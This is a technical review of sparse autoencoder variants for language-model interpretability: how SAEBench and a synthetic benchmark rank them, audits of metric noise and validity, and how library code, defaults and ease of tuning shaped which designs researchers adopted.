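**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** uses one classifier for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect and dentist. The code zeroes the latents most important for one class and measures how much each classifier's accuracy falls. If the accountant classifier loses 30 points and the others lose 5 on average, the score is 0.25. A high score means different classes use different latents.

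SCR and TPP scores depend on how many latents the code sets to zero. Karvonen and colleagues tested from 5 to 500 latents and present their main results for 20.

### How the variants ranked

| Metric | Best | Worst | TopK and JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, L0 below 100 | BatchTopK | ReLU | TopK second, JumpReLU third |
| Sparse probing, one latent | Matryoshka at L0 of 40–200; ReLU above 200 | No clear loser | Little separation |
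| Absorption | Matryoshka | ReLU | In between |
| SCR | Matryoshka | ReLU | In between |
| TPP | Matryoshka | ReLU | In between |

The rankings for absorption, SCR and TPP apply to the usual L0 range of about 40 to 200. Above that range, Matryoshka often loses its lead. Karvonen and colleagues plot the scores of TopK and JumpReLU on these metrics but don't say which does better. Even for loss recovered, most variants were about equal at L0s from 100 to 500, and only ReLU and p-annealing still scored lower.

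Matryoshka SAEs came only fifth of seven on loss recovered at low L0, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have picked a different variant. But on absorption and SCR, Karvonen and colleagues put the lead of hierarchical designs such as Matryoshka at 30% to 40%. The lead grew with the number of latents, as most variants got worse on both metrics between 4,000 and 65,000 latents, while Matryoshka SAEs lost little on absorption and generally improved on SCR.

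Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. That is plausible, but Gemma 2 2B is still the only model in their main comparison on which Matryoshka shows this advantage.

Sparse probing separated the variants poorly because their scores fell within a narrow range. Every SAE still easily beat the 0.65 accuracy of a classifier that uses a single entry of the activation vector.

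Karvonen and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on two versions of Pythia-1B, the finished model and the same network with random weights. The two versions' scores differed clearly on sparse probing and SCR, but the finished model scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability. Since that metric barely distinguishes a trained language model from a random one, it is unlikely to distinguish two SAE variants of similar quality.

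### Five runs of one SAE

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audited six of the evaluations. One of the six was sae-probes, a later addition to SAEBench that runs sparse probing on 113 datasets instead of 5. Chanin is a co-author of SAEBench and helped write its absorption test. He left that test out of the audit because it diagnoses one specific fault, and he left out unlearning because it needs chat models.

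Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed, which affects things like which latents the code samples and how it trains the classifiers. Any change in the score was therefore noise from the benchmark itself.

From the standard deviation s of the five scores, he worked out how far apart two SAEs must be, each scored once, before the gap means anything. The difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of s, he multiplied by 2.78 rather than the usual 1.96:

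smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation as share of mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
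| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

TPP with 50 latents is nearly useless for a single comparison. If one SAE scores 0.094, another would have to score about 0.177, nearly twice as much, for a user to trust the difference. Sparse probing with k = 1, the version in SAEBench's main results, requires a gap of 0.035, about nine times the gap sae-probes requires.

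By Chanin's formula, averaging five runs of each SAE cuts the smallest reliable difference from 3.9 to about 1.5 standard deviations. He writes 1.0, which doesn't follow from the formula. He repeated the exercise on three other SAEs, including ones for GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.1 8B, and found a similar pattern, though the noise varied by up to a factor of two.

The large gaps in SAEBench pass this test. With 20 latents zeroed, the Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.263 on SCR with a standard deviation of 0.008, so the smallest reliable difference is about 0.03. A 30% lead over that score would be about 0.08, so noise in the benchmark can't explain Matryoshka's advantage. But these five runs don't measure the randomness in training, which makes two SAEs with identical settings come out differently.

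A further test showed that some metrics depend on only half of the SAE. Chanin shuffled the dictionary of a Gemma Scope SAE so that each latent had another latent's direction, which turned its reconstructions into nonsense. The scores for sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability hardly changed, because they depend only on when latents fire. The scores for SCR, TPP and RAVEL collapsed. The metrics with the least noise are therefore mostly ones that don't measure whether the dictionary is right.

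### Scores that fall as training goes on

An SAE should generally improve with training, so its score on a good metric should rise. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs for 1.5 billion tokens, using k = 50 and k = 100 for each design. He saved each SAE 28 times during training and ran the benchmarks on the saved copies.

Reconstruction, sae-probes, sparse probing, automated interpretability and the combined RAVEL score all improved with more training. TPP improved when the code zeroed ten or fewer latents, but fell for all four SAEs when it zeroed 50 or more. SCR fell for all four at 50 or more, and for both BatchTopK SAEs even at 10. For the one with k = 50, SCR fell by 0.065 per billion tokens. A researcher who picked checkpoints by the falling scores would have stopped training early.

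Chanin takes the declines as evidence that the metrics are faulty, but the metrics could be correct. Sparsity rewards absorption, so an SAE could become worse at separating concepts even as its reconstruction improves. Tests on language models can't settle the question, because nobody knows the models' true features.

Chanin then tested whether the metrics could separate similar SAEs. He trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, each with three training seeds, that differed only in how many inner widths the trainer sampled at each step, from one to four. He split the variation in each score into the parts due to the version, the training seed, and fluctuation between saved copies of the same SAE.

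Only 7 of the 34 scores clearly separated the versions, meaning that the version explained over 20% of the variation. Random scores would exceed 20% less than once in a thousand tries. Four of the seven were basic measurements: squared error, explained variance, cosine similarity and the share of live latents. The others were sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5 and the combined RAVEL score. For sparse probing with k = 1, the version explained 5% of the variation and the training seed explained 71%.

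Nine of the scores, including SCR and TPP with ten latents, had a different winner for each of the three seeds. Random picks would produce three different winners about 38% of the time, so this doesn't prove that the scores are pure noise. It does show that a researcher with one training run risks choosing a variant that wouldn't win with another seed.

The reliable scores also disagreed. The version with one sampled width had lower squared error on every seed, while the version with two scored better on sae-probes at k = 5, so a user couldn't have chosen between them with better measurements alone.

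Chanin also measured how similarly the metrics ranked the SAEs, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation across pairs of metrics was 0.44 for the four BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar Matryoshka SAEs. In the second group, even two rankings from the same metric, sparse probing at k = 1 and k = 10, had a correlation of −0.4.

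An average of 0.44 is not high for SAEs chosen to be very different. The test also used only two designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, so it doesn't directly show how well SAEBench can separate TopK from JumpReLU on a language model. TopK and JumpReLU seem closer to each other in behaviour than BatchTopK and Matryoshka are, which suggests that SAEBench would separate them less well.

### A test with known features

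*SynthSAEBench*, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026, avoids the problem of unknown features by making up the activations. The standard version has 16,384 features, each a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions, and adjusts the directions to reduce their overlap. It generates each activation vector in four steps:

1. It draws a random number for every feature and switches on those above a threshold. Common features have low thresholds and rare ones high thresholds, so firing rates range from 40% down to 0.05%. The random numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to occur together.
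2. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, arranged in 128 family trees. A child can fire only when its parent does, and at most one child of each parent can fire, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both.
3. It gives each active feature a strength, usually around 4 or 5, and scales a child's strength with its parent's.
4. It adds up the active directions, multiplied by their strengths, and adds a constant offset.

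On average, 34 features are active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. They used L0s from 15 to 45, with five seeds for each, and each SAE took 15 to 20 minutes to train on one H100, a data-centre graphics card.

They matched each latent to the true feature with the closest direction and checked whether the two fired on the same inputs. The F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect latent, combines precision, the share of the latent's firings that occur when the feature is active, with recall, the share of the feature's firings that the latent catches.

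Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1, peaking at about 0.88, and their directions were closest to the true ones, but their reconstruction was poor. They lost much of this advantage at low L0 because of dead latents. JumpReLU and BatchTopK had nearly identical F1 at L0s of 20 and 25 and were very close on the other measures. The L1 design did not lead on the standard data, but its directions were closest to the true ones when feature strengths varied more. Matching pursuit, an iterative solver, had the best reconstruction but poor features.

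Logistic classifiers trained on the same activations with the correct answers reached an average F1 of 0.97. They have an unfair advantage, because SAEs are trained without the answers. Still, their score shows that the activations contained information that no SAE variant fully recovered. Raising L0 didn't solve the problem, because latents then detected more of the true firings but also fired wrongly more often.

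Every feature in the data is a single direction, which may not be true of language models, and the designers had to guess the firing rates and the hierarchy. The hierarchy matters for the ranking because Matryoshka SAEs were designed for parent and child features. But Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the depth of the trees and the strength of the correlations.

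### Checking SAEBench against the truth

Chanin used the synthetic data for the last part of his audit. He trained 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven L0s each, and built synthetic versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. He then ranked the SAEs by each metric and by how closely their directions matched the true features, and compared the rankings.

Sparse probing results correlated fairly well with the truth (0.48 to 0.87) for features or combinations of features that the SAEs were wide enough to learn, but the method was poor at separating good SAEs from better ones. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, although their match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

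With ten latents, TPP's ranking of the SAEs was almost unrelated to their true quality (correlation −0.03). SCR's correlation was 0.65 with ten latents, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500, so at 500 better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Even with ten latents, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. The case is strong against TPP but weaker against SCR with ten latents, because SCR's correlation with the truth at that setting was about as high as sparse probing's. That correlation dropped to −0.10 on one modified version of the synthetic data and rose to 0.90 on another, but each figure comes from only five trained SAEs and one seed.

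The two benchmarks also partly depend on each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their synthetic data is realistic because it reproduces patterns from language models, including Matryoshka's good results on SAEBench. Chanin then uses the same data to judge SAEBench. The data also reproduces other known results, such as SAEs failing to match simple classifiers, so the argument isn't fully circular. But if SAEBench's metrics are unreliable, agreement with them is weaker evidence that the synthetic data resembles a real model.

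### The wrong L0

All these tests compare variants at a range of L0s and treat L0 as a free choice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that any variant will learn wrong features if L0 is set too low or too high.

Suppose features A and B point in perpendicular directions, each with strength 1, and B is present in half of the inputs that contain A. The SAE can use only one latent on these inputs. If the latent points along A alone, the squared error is 1 when B is present and 0 when it isn't, for an average of 0.5. If it points along A plus half of B, the error is 0.25 either way. Training therefore favours the mixed latent, although no such feature exists. When two features rarely occur together, the latent for one picks up a negative amount of the other, so a latent for French poetry might contain a little "not Harry Potter".

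Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a toy dataset of five features, two of them active on average. They started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8 instead of 2, and training moved it away from that solution. In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, the trained SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct features and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. A plot of error against L0, the main evidence in the 2024 papers, would therefore have led researchers to reject the correct SAE.

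An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but the damage was less widespread, and many latents were still correct. Lowering L0 to the right value during training gave the correct features, but SAEs that started with an L0 that was too low never fully recovered, even after the researchers raised it.

To find the right L0 without knowing the features, they measure how much the dictionary directions overlap. Latents that mix features share components, so their directions are more similar. In the toy data, the overlap was smallest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen this way coincided with the best sparse-probing scores. They conclude that most SAEs in use have an L0 that is too low.

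The toy results convincingly show that lower error can mean worse features, but it is less clear whether a language model has one correct L0. In the larger synthetic benchmark, the F1 of most designs fell as L0 rose, while the match between their directions and the true ones held steady or improved. The best L0 there so depends on whether the user cares more about when latents fire or about their directions. Karvonen and colleagues likewise found no single L0 that was best for all their metrics, and suggested 50 to 150 as a compromise.

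The objection weakens several earlier comparisons. Bussmann and colleagues, for example, compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU only at L0s up to about 64. If the right L0 for Gemma 2 2B is higher, the winner may simply have been better at exploiting mixed latents. Squared error, which can favour the wrong SAE, was also the measure that separated SAEs most clearly in Chanin's audit. Its signal was 14 times its noise, compared with 5 to 7 times for sae-probes and about 2 for automated interpretability.

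### What a proper comparison costs

A fair comparison of variants needs several L0s, because rankings change with L0, and several training seeds, because a single run can rank the variants wrongly. One researcher who tried to confirm improvements to SAEs on language models estimated that properly testing one change can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing. That is a lot for an independent researcher, especially when the metrics may give conflicting results.

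The figure is plausible for SAEs of the size in Chanin's audit. Comparing one new design with one old one at six L0s and three seeds takes 36 SAEs. Each 1.5-billion-token training run in the audit took about 12 hours on an H100, so training all 36 would take about 432 hours. Benchmarking them at about two hours each would add 72 hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, the total is about $1,000 for one layer of one small language model.

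Smaller tests cost far less. Based on the price of Karvonen's example run, training and scoring 36 SAEs would cost perhaps $20 in computing, plus fees for the language model that judges interpretability. But those SAEs are small and briefly trained. Karvonen and colleagues saw clearer differences between variants in wider SAEs, so a small test can rule out a bad idea but is less likely to detect a small improvement.

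### Could users have chosen on evidence?

Users had good evidence that the newer designs reconstruct activations better than the L1 design. Independent groups found this in 2024, and SAEBench confirmed it with more metrics. The evidence that the newer designs' features are also better is weaker and depends on L0. With about 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, ReLU SAEs had the best one-latent probing scores of any variant.

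There was also good evidence, from March 2025, that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption on Gemma 2 2B. The gap was large, and in later synthetic tests Matryoshka SAEs had the best features by a measure that doesn't use SCR or TPP. A researcher who mainly cared about absorption could have chosen the design for that reason, accepting worse reconstruction.

Researchers could not have chosen among TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU on this kind of evidence. BatchTopK led in loss recovered at low L0, where low error is least trustworthy, and it was nearly equal to JumpReLU on the synthetic data. Most of these tests also came too late to influence the first switch, away from the L1 design in 2024, when the SAEBench paper was not yet out and the audit of its metrics was two years away. The ability to set L0 directly and the quality of the available trainer were sensible reasons to prefer one of the three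 designs.

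## Does a method spread when its code is missing, faulty or badly tuned?

Benchmarks gave researchers little reason to prefer any one of TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU to the other two, so they may have chosen based on the available tools. Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Deep neural networks are a well-known example. Researchers had the main ideas decades before graphics processors made them practical, and in the meantime the ideas looked like failures.

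Hooker's argument also covers software. For decades many AI researchers worked in LISP and Prolog, which suit symbolic reasoning but make neural networks awkward to write. Hooker also discusses capsule networks, an image recognition design with steps that run slowly on chips built for matrix multiplication. All six SAE variants run well on those chips, so software matters more than hardware for them.

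If SAEs are subject to the same lottery, a method without library code should spread slowly, however good it is. A method with a poor implementation should get a poor reputation, and one with good code should gain users even if a better method exists. Hooker concedes that such claims are hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with different tools. JumpReLU comes close to a test because two laboratories published different recipes for training it. By early 2025, both shared libraries had Google DeepMind's recipe, but neither had Anthropic's.

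### Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe

In January 2025, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, described how Anthropic trains its SAEs. Each latent has its own learned threshold θ, and the gradient for θ comes from a window around it, as in DeepMind's recipe. The loss is different. For dictionary directions of length one, it is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ tanh(4zᵢ) + λₚ Σ ReLU(θᵢ − zᵢ)

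The middle term is the sparsity penalty. The tanh function rises steeply from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty is 0.38λ for an activation of 0.1, 0.96λ for 0.5, and almost exactly λ for anything above 1. Suppose λ is 10 and a latent's direction doesn't overlap with the others. Keeping the latent then lowers the loss only if its activation is above √10, or about 3.2, where the penalty is flat. Every latent worth keeping therefore adds the same penalty, and the penalty doesn't shrink its activation.

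Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues had tried a tanh penalty on ReLU SAEs in early 2024. They chose it because it pushes a barely active latent toward zero as hard as the L1 penalty does, but leaves a strongly active one alone. The push on weak latents probably makes the recipe easier to train. DeepMind's penalty on the number of active latents can lower L0 only by moving the thresholds, whereas the tanh penalty also trains the encoder and pushes weak activations down on every input where they occur.

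The last term, the pre-act loss, keeps latents from dying. It adds a small penalty whenever a latent falls below its threshold, so an inactive latent still gets a gradient. TopK's AuxK term has the same purpose. The weight λₚ has to be tiny because nearly every latent is inactive on nearly every input. Conerly and colleagues set it to 3 in a million. In an SAE with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50, for example, an average latent fires on about 0.15% of inputs and is penalized on the other 99.85%.

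The recipe also uses a very long warm-up, in which the penalty weight λ rises linearly from zero until the last step of training. In the SAELens guide's sample run for an L1 SAE, the warm-up ends after 5% of the steps. Conerly and colleagues also set the encoder's initial biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input. The SAE first learns to reconstruct with far too many active latents, and the rising penalty then stops most of them from firing.

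### What readers had to work out for themselves

Conerly and colleagues published no code. They wrote that they hadn't extensively ablated their choices, meaning that they hadn't removed each one to see what it contributed, and they asked readers to treat the post like preliminary results from a colleague. The description is detailed, but anyone who tried to implement it would have run into problems:

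- The page first gave the wrong range for the starting decoder weights, 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions in an activation vector. For GPT-2 Small, with 768 dimensions, anyone who copied the early version started with weights about 28 times too small.
- The formulas use t for the logarithm of the threshold, and the text then sets t to 0.1 at the start. Read literally, this gives a starting threshold of about 1.1. SAELens' sample code for the recipe uses a starting threshold of 0.1, which may or may not be what Anthropic does.
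- The formula for the pre-act loss contains the activation after the threshold, which is zero for every silent latent. With that formula the loss could lower a silent latent's threshold but could not strengthen its response to the input. The name suggests that Anthropic uses the pre-activation, which would do both.
- One paragraph gives a penalty weight of around 10, and a later one calls 20 a reasonable default. SAELens' sample uses 5.

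Working code would have settled all four. None would stop an experienced researcher, but each gives researchers another reason to suspect their own implementation when a run goes badly.

### From a shrug to library support

According to a SAELens maintainer, the community "basically shrugged and ignored" the recipe. The maintainer blames the lack of code, benchmarks and any theoretical justification for the changes. People who wanted JumpReLU already had DeepMind's version in both libraries, and most practitioners used BatchTopK anyway.

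The maintainer tried Anthropic's recipe because the experiments for *Sparse but Wrong* needed JumpReLU SAEs to compare with BatchTopK. The SAEs trained without trouble, and changing the penalty weight changed L0, as it does with the L1 design. The recipe also worked on toy data, where the maintainer had never got DeepMind's version to work. SAELens then gained an option for the recipe, probably around August 2025, when the paper came out, about seven months after Anthropic's post.

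The recipe did well in two tests. On the paper's toy data, which has 50 features and a true L0 of 11, a wide range of penalty weights gave an L0 close to 11, so the SAE found roughly the right sparsity without being given it. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU did better than BatchTopK at high L0 when compared using probes that read 16 latents. BatchTopK has a single threshold for the whole SAE, while each JumpReLU latent has its own. The maintainer thinks the JumpReLU thresholds stay near the right level even at high L0, the same effect as in the toy data.

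This is encouraging but thin evidence. It covers one layer of one model, the advantage appeared only at high L0, and the person who ran the comparison also wrote the library code and recommended the recipe. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the tendency of L0 to stick as a strength of Anthropic's method, and it is one if the SAE sticks at the correct value. But a researcher who wants an L0 of 50 for another reason, such as matching an earlier paper, may have to search hard for a weight that gives it.

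BatchTopK is a useful comparison for judging whether the missing code caused the delay, because its inventors posted the method in mid-2024 together with the training code. *BatchTopK* encouraged others to validate its results and suggested tests against gated and JumpReLU SAEs. SAELens still took longer to support BatchTopK than it later took to support Anthropic's recipe. During those months, though, anyone could train a BatchTopK SAE from the inventors' repository, while nobody outside Anthropic could train its JumpReLU SAEs without first solving the puzzles above.

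The original L1 design is a counterexample to a strong version of the lottery. Anthropic published no code for it either, yet Neel Nanda soon wrote an open replication, and within months two libraries had trainers for it. Nothing else did the same job, so researchers wanted it enough to write the code themselves. The 2025 recipe offered a better way to do something the libraries could already do, so few people had a reason to implement it. SAELens added it when one of the library's maintainers needed it. Neuronpedia (2026) credits SAELens' recent work on JumpReLU, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs to one person, David Chanin, so what the library supports depends a good deal on what he is studying.

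### A bandwidth in the wrong units

In the meantime, SAELens users who wanted JumpReLU had DeepMind's recipe, which by the same maintainer's account needs about 2 billion tokens. This is affordable for small models. At the prices Karvonen reports, training six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for 2 billion tokens would cost about $12. But it would take around 60 hours on one consumer graphics card, and L0 might not respond to the penalty for the first 30, so a researcher might not discover a bad penalty weight for more than a day.

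Some of this difficulty may come from a default setting in the library. DeepMind's bandwidth of 0.001 assumes activation vectors with a mean squared length of 1. SAELens had the same default bandwidth. The scaling that its maintainers recommend for JumpReLU, however, follows Anthropic, which gives the vectors an average length of √n. Gemma 2 2B has activations with 2,304 dimensions, so these vectors are about 48 times longer than DeepMind's. In SAELens' units, DeepMind's window would be

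0.001 × √2304 = 0.048

A user who combined the default with this scaling trained with a window about 48 times too narrow.

In version 6, SAELens' maintainers raised the default bandwidth from 0.001 to 0.05 and the starting threshold from 0.001 to 0.01. They wrote that the wider bandwidth makes JumpReLU SAEs more responsive during training and didn't mention units, but 0.05 is almost exactly DeepMind's value after unit conversion. Version 6 is dated 14 July 2025 on piwheels, so the old default bandwidth had been in place for about eight months, since the library gained a JumpReLU trainer.

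How much could a narrow window slow training? On average, the estimated gradient doesn't depend much on the window's width ε. A narrower window contains fewer inputs, though, and each contributes a push proportional to 1/ε, so the estimate is noisier. The typical size of the gradient, noise included, grows as 1/√ε. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each step by this typical size. When noise dominates, as it should for latents that rarely come near their thresholds, progress per step is therefore proportional to

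1 ÷ (1/√ε) = √ε

By a rough estimate, a window 48 times too narrow would make the thresholds move about seven times more slowly, which is enough to make a normal run look broken.

Some evidence fits this account. *Dictionary learning via sparse autoencoders on neural network activations*, by Marks, Karvonen and Mueller, describes an option in their library that scales activations the way DeepMind does, and calls it very helpful for carrying settings over between layers and models. Karvonen and colleagues used that library to train the JumpReLU SAEs for SAEBench on 500 million tokens, a quarter of what SAELens' maintainers advise. JumpReLU still came third of seven on loss recovered at low L0, so those runs weren't obviously broken.

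Other evidence fits it less well. The maintainers still advised 2 billion tokens or more in April 2026, long after they had changed the default. But their sample code for DeepMind's loss sets the bandwidth to 0.01, about a fifth of the converted value, so people who copy it may still be training with too narrow a bandwidth. Running the same recipe at several bandwidths would settle the question at little cost.

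Even a correctly scaled bandwidth may not suit every latent. In the discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the design's inventors suspected that a single bandwidth is too narrow for some latents and too wide for others. Each latent could have its own bandwidth, but the inventors had no reliable way to adjust it during training. They had also tried larger batches and momentum to reduce the noise, and neither seemed to help much.

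If the units explanation is right, JumpReLU's reputation for being hard to train comes partly from one default value in a configuration file. Everyone had the code, and it implemented the right equations, but the default was only suitable for activations on a different scale.

### Fixes in dictionary_learning

The other shared library, dictionary_learning, also had problems in its first year. Its first packaged version is dated 12 February 2025 on PyPI (2025), the index from which Python users install packages. Until then people copied the code from GitHub, and those copies lack the corrections listed in the notes for that version. The developers fixed the JumpReLU trainer, reworked the AuxK loss for TopK, and moved the step that resets dictionary directions to length one so that it follows each optimizer step. They also stopped normalizing the activations of gated SAEs by default when people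 use a trained SAE.

One of the AuxK fixes is simple enough to work through. Only the dead latents should learn from the AuxK term, so the code must treat e, the error that the live latents leave, as a fixed target. In the old version, gradients could also flow back through e into the live latents. For a single direction, the loss that those latents saw was

e² + α(e − ê)²

where ê is the dead latents' prediction. Setting the slope with respect to e to zero gives

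e = αê / (1 + α)

With the usual α of 1/32, the live latents learned to leave a gap of ê/33, about 3% of whatever the dead latents predicted, when they should have left none. This bug seems too small to reverse a ranking by itself. The notes don't describe the other AuxK changes in enough detail for a similar estimate.

The comparisons published in 2024 did not use the faulty versions, because the inventors of gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs and the researchers at Anthropic all used their own code. It is harder to tell for SAEBench, whose SAEs came from dictionary_learning and whose paper appeared in March 2025, only weeks after the library's packaged version. Karvonen worked on both projects and described the library's eight designs as tested, so he very likely trained the final SAEs with the corrected code, though the dates alone can't prove it.

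Projects that copied the trainers by hand are at greater risk. The vision-language project that took its trainers from dictionary_learning still has the misspelling "matroyshka" in a file name. The library's developers corrected that spelling just after they fixed the AuxK loss, so the copy predates the spelling correction and may also lack the AuxK fix. A copied folder also usually has no record of when it was copied, whereas a project that installs a package can report its version number.

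According to Decode Research's release notes, SAELens began rescaling the decoder of TopK SAEs during training in version 6.14.0, released on 10 October 2025. Version 6.14.2, released later that day, changed the default behaviour of the evaluation function to match the command-line tool. Before then, evaluating the same SAE in a notebook and from the command line could give different results, even if the user changed no settings.

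In version 6, the maintainers also removed ghost grads, an older method for reviving dead latents, and several ways of initializing the decoder and normalizing the error. They found that so many options confused newcomers. Anyone who wants to rerun a recipe that used them exactly as before needs an older version of the library.

### What the documentation recommends

Since October 2025, SAELens' training guide has carried a label for each design. In April 2026 the labels and remarks were as follows:

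| Design | Label | Maintainers' remark |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | State of the art | Easy to train |
| JumpReLU | State of the art | Possibly better than BatchTopK, but may be trickier to train |
| Matryoshka | State of the art | Best on many metrics, but takes some understanding to train well |
| ReLU with L1 | Legacy | Easy to train and good for learning about SAEs |
| TopK | Legacy | Not recommended for most uses |
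| Gated | Legacy | Not recommended for most uses |
| Matching pursuit | Research | Mainly for people who study new designs |

The maintainers cite no benchmark next to these labels, which combine judgements about how good a method is and how easy it is to use. BatchTopK and JumpReLU have the same label although JumpReLU may be better, and BatchTopK gets the warmer remark because it is easier. The maintainers' advice is probably right for someone who just wants a working SAE. But it also means that users choose BatchTopK partly because the maintainers find JumpReLU difficult, and that difficulty may come from a badly scaled default.

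The advice has a large audience. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword*, a list of packages with usage figures, showed 16,800 monthly downloads for SAELens and 194 for dictionary_learning. The gap exaggerates the difference in users, since people often copy dictionary_learning instead of installing it, and automated systems can download a popular package many times a day. The projects' GitHub stars on the same list were much closer, at 313 and 253. SAELens' maintainers also expect most of their users to load SAEs rather than train them, and the labels matter little to those users.

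The maintainers added the labels in October 2025. By then, according to one of them, most practitioners who trained their own SAEs already avoided JumpReLU. Karvonen had also recommended BatchTopK as a default for dictionary_learning before the labels appeared. In SAELens, at least, the advice mostly reflected what experienced users were already doing, though it may have helped spread those habits to newcomers.

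The sample code doesn't follow the advice. The first complete run in SAELens' guide trains an L1 SAE on a tiny model, and the maintainers' example of an uploaded SAE to copy from is also an L1 SAE, for the first Gemma model. A newcomer who pastes the first block of code therefore gets the design labelled legacy. The third library to offer advice, from the group behind Llama Scope, has the same mismatch. OpenMOSS's *Train SAEs* uses ReLU "for simplicity" in code next to a comment that modern SAEs often use JumpReLU or BatchTopK. ReLU is also the default activation function in OpenMOSS's *Sparse Dictionary Models*.

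Recent papers that train their own SAEs mostly use TopK and its descendants, though some people still train the L1 design, as one of the 2026 SAEs for Qwen shows. If defaults and sample code decided what people train, L1 should still dominate among newcomers. Researchers who write papers evidently change the sample code when they have a reason to.

### Methods with code and few users

The clearest evidence against the lottery explanation is that some methods had library code but few users. dictionary_learning has trainers for gated SAEs, p-annealing, and the two combined. They all use the same data pipeline, training loop and evaluation script as BatchTopK, so training one method instead of another in this library takes little extra effort.

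P-annealing modifies the L1 penalty. It charges each latent its activation raised to a power p, which starts at 1 and falls during training:

penalty = λ Σ zᵢᵖ

At p = 1, activations of 3 and 0.1 incur penalties of 3 and 0.1, in units of λ. At p = 0.5 the penalties are 1.73 and 0.32, and at p = 0.2 they are 1.25 and 0.63. As p approaches 0, every active latent incurs the same penalty, so the total comes close to a count of active latents. Karvonen and Marks are among the method's inventors, so it had about as good a start in a shared library as any method could have. SAEBench also included it among its seven designs. Yet no large public suite seems to use it.

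P-annealing's results are enough to explain its limited adoption. On SAEBench, it scored lower than most of the newer designs on loss recovered. It also keeps the main inconvenience of the L1 design, which is that the user has to search for a penalty weight, and it adds a schedule for p.

Gated SAEs are a better test because their results were good. They matched TopK in Anthropic's comparison and had fewer latents that activated very often. Both libraries added trainers for them, yet few gated SAEs have been published, and those are small. A better explanation than missing code or poor performance is that gated SAEs take more compute per training step, have two encoder paths to understand, and need a penalty weight, and by the summer of 2024 users could get similar results with simpler designs.

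Marks and colleagues, the developers of dictionary_learning, also tried ideas of their own and then dropped them. They replaced the L1 penalty with one based on entropy, but it worked badly, splitting the latents into dead ones and ones that fired on nearly every input. They also trained "MLP stretchers", which take the input of a network component and predict its output. They judged the results decent but didn't pursue the idea, and they warned that the code would probably disappear from future versions. Models of this kind, now called transcoders, later gained a following and support in other libraries, but having code in dictionary_learning did little to spread them.

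### Setting k directly

Among the methods that have code, ease of tuning best explains which ones researchers use. TopK and BatchTopK users set L0 directly, while L1, gated and JumpReLU SAEs usually require a search for the right penalty weight.

Researchers often give ease of tuning as their reason for choosing a method. Bussmann and colleagues claim only that BatchTopK's reconstruction is comparable to JumpReLU's, and present its advantage as letting users set L0 directly, without a "costly hyperparameter sweep". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used mostly BatchTopK in the toy experiments for *Sparse but Wrong* because its L0 is easy to set. *An Introduction to SAEs and their Variants for Mech Interp*, a guide for newcomers, calls the same property of TopK "handy" and adds that most later variants build on TopK.

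The saving depends on the size of the job. Suppose a researcher wants SAEs at three L0 levels and needs three attempts to find each penalty weight. That takes nine runs instead of three. The six extra runs cost about $1.20 at Karvonen's prices. Runs of 1.5 billion tokens take about 12 hours each on an H100, so six more add 72 hours and cost about $144 at $2 an hour. Anthropic's warm-up also makes early stopping harder, because the penalty doesn't reach full strength until the last step and the final L0 is unknown until then.

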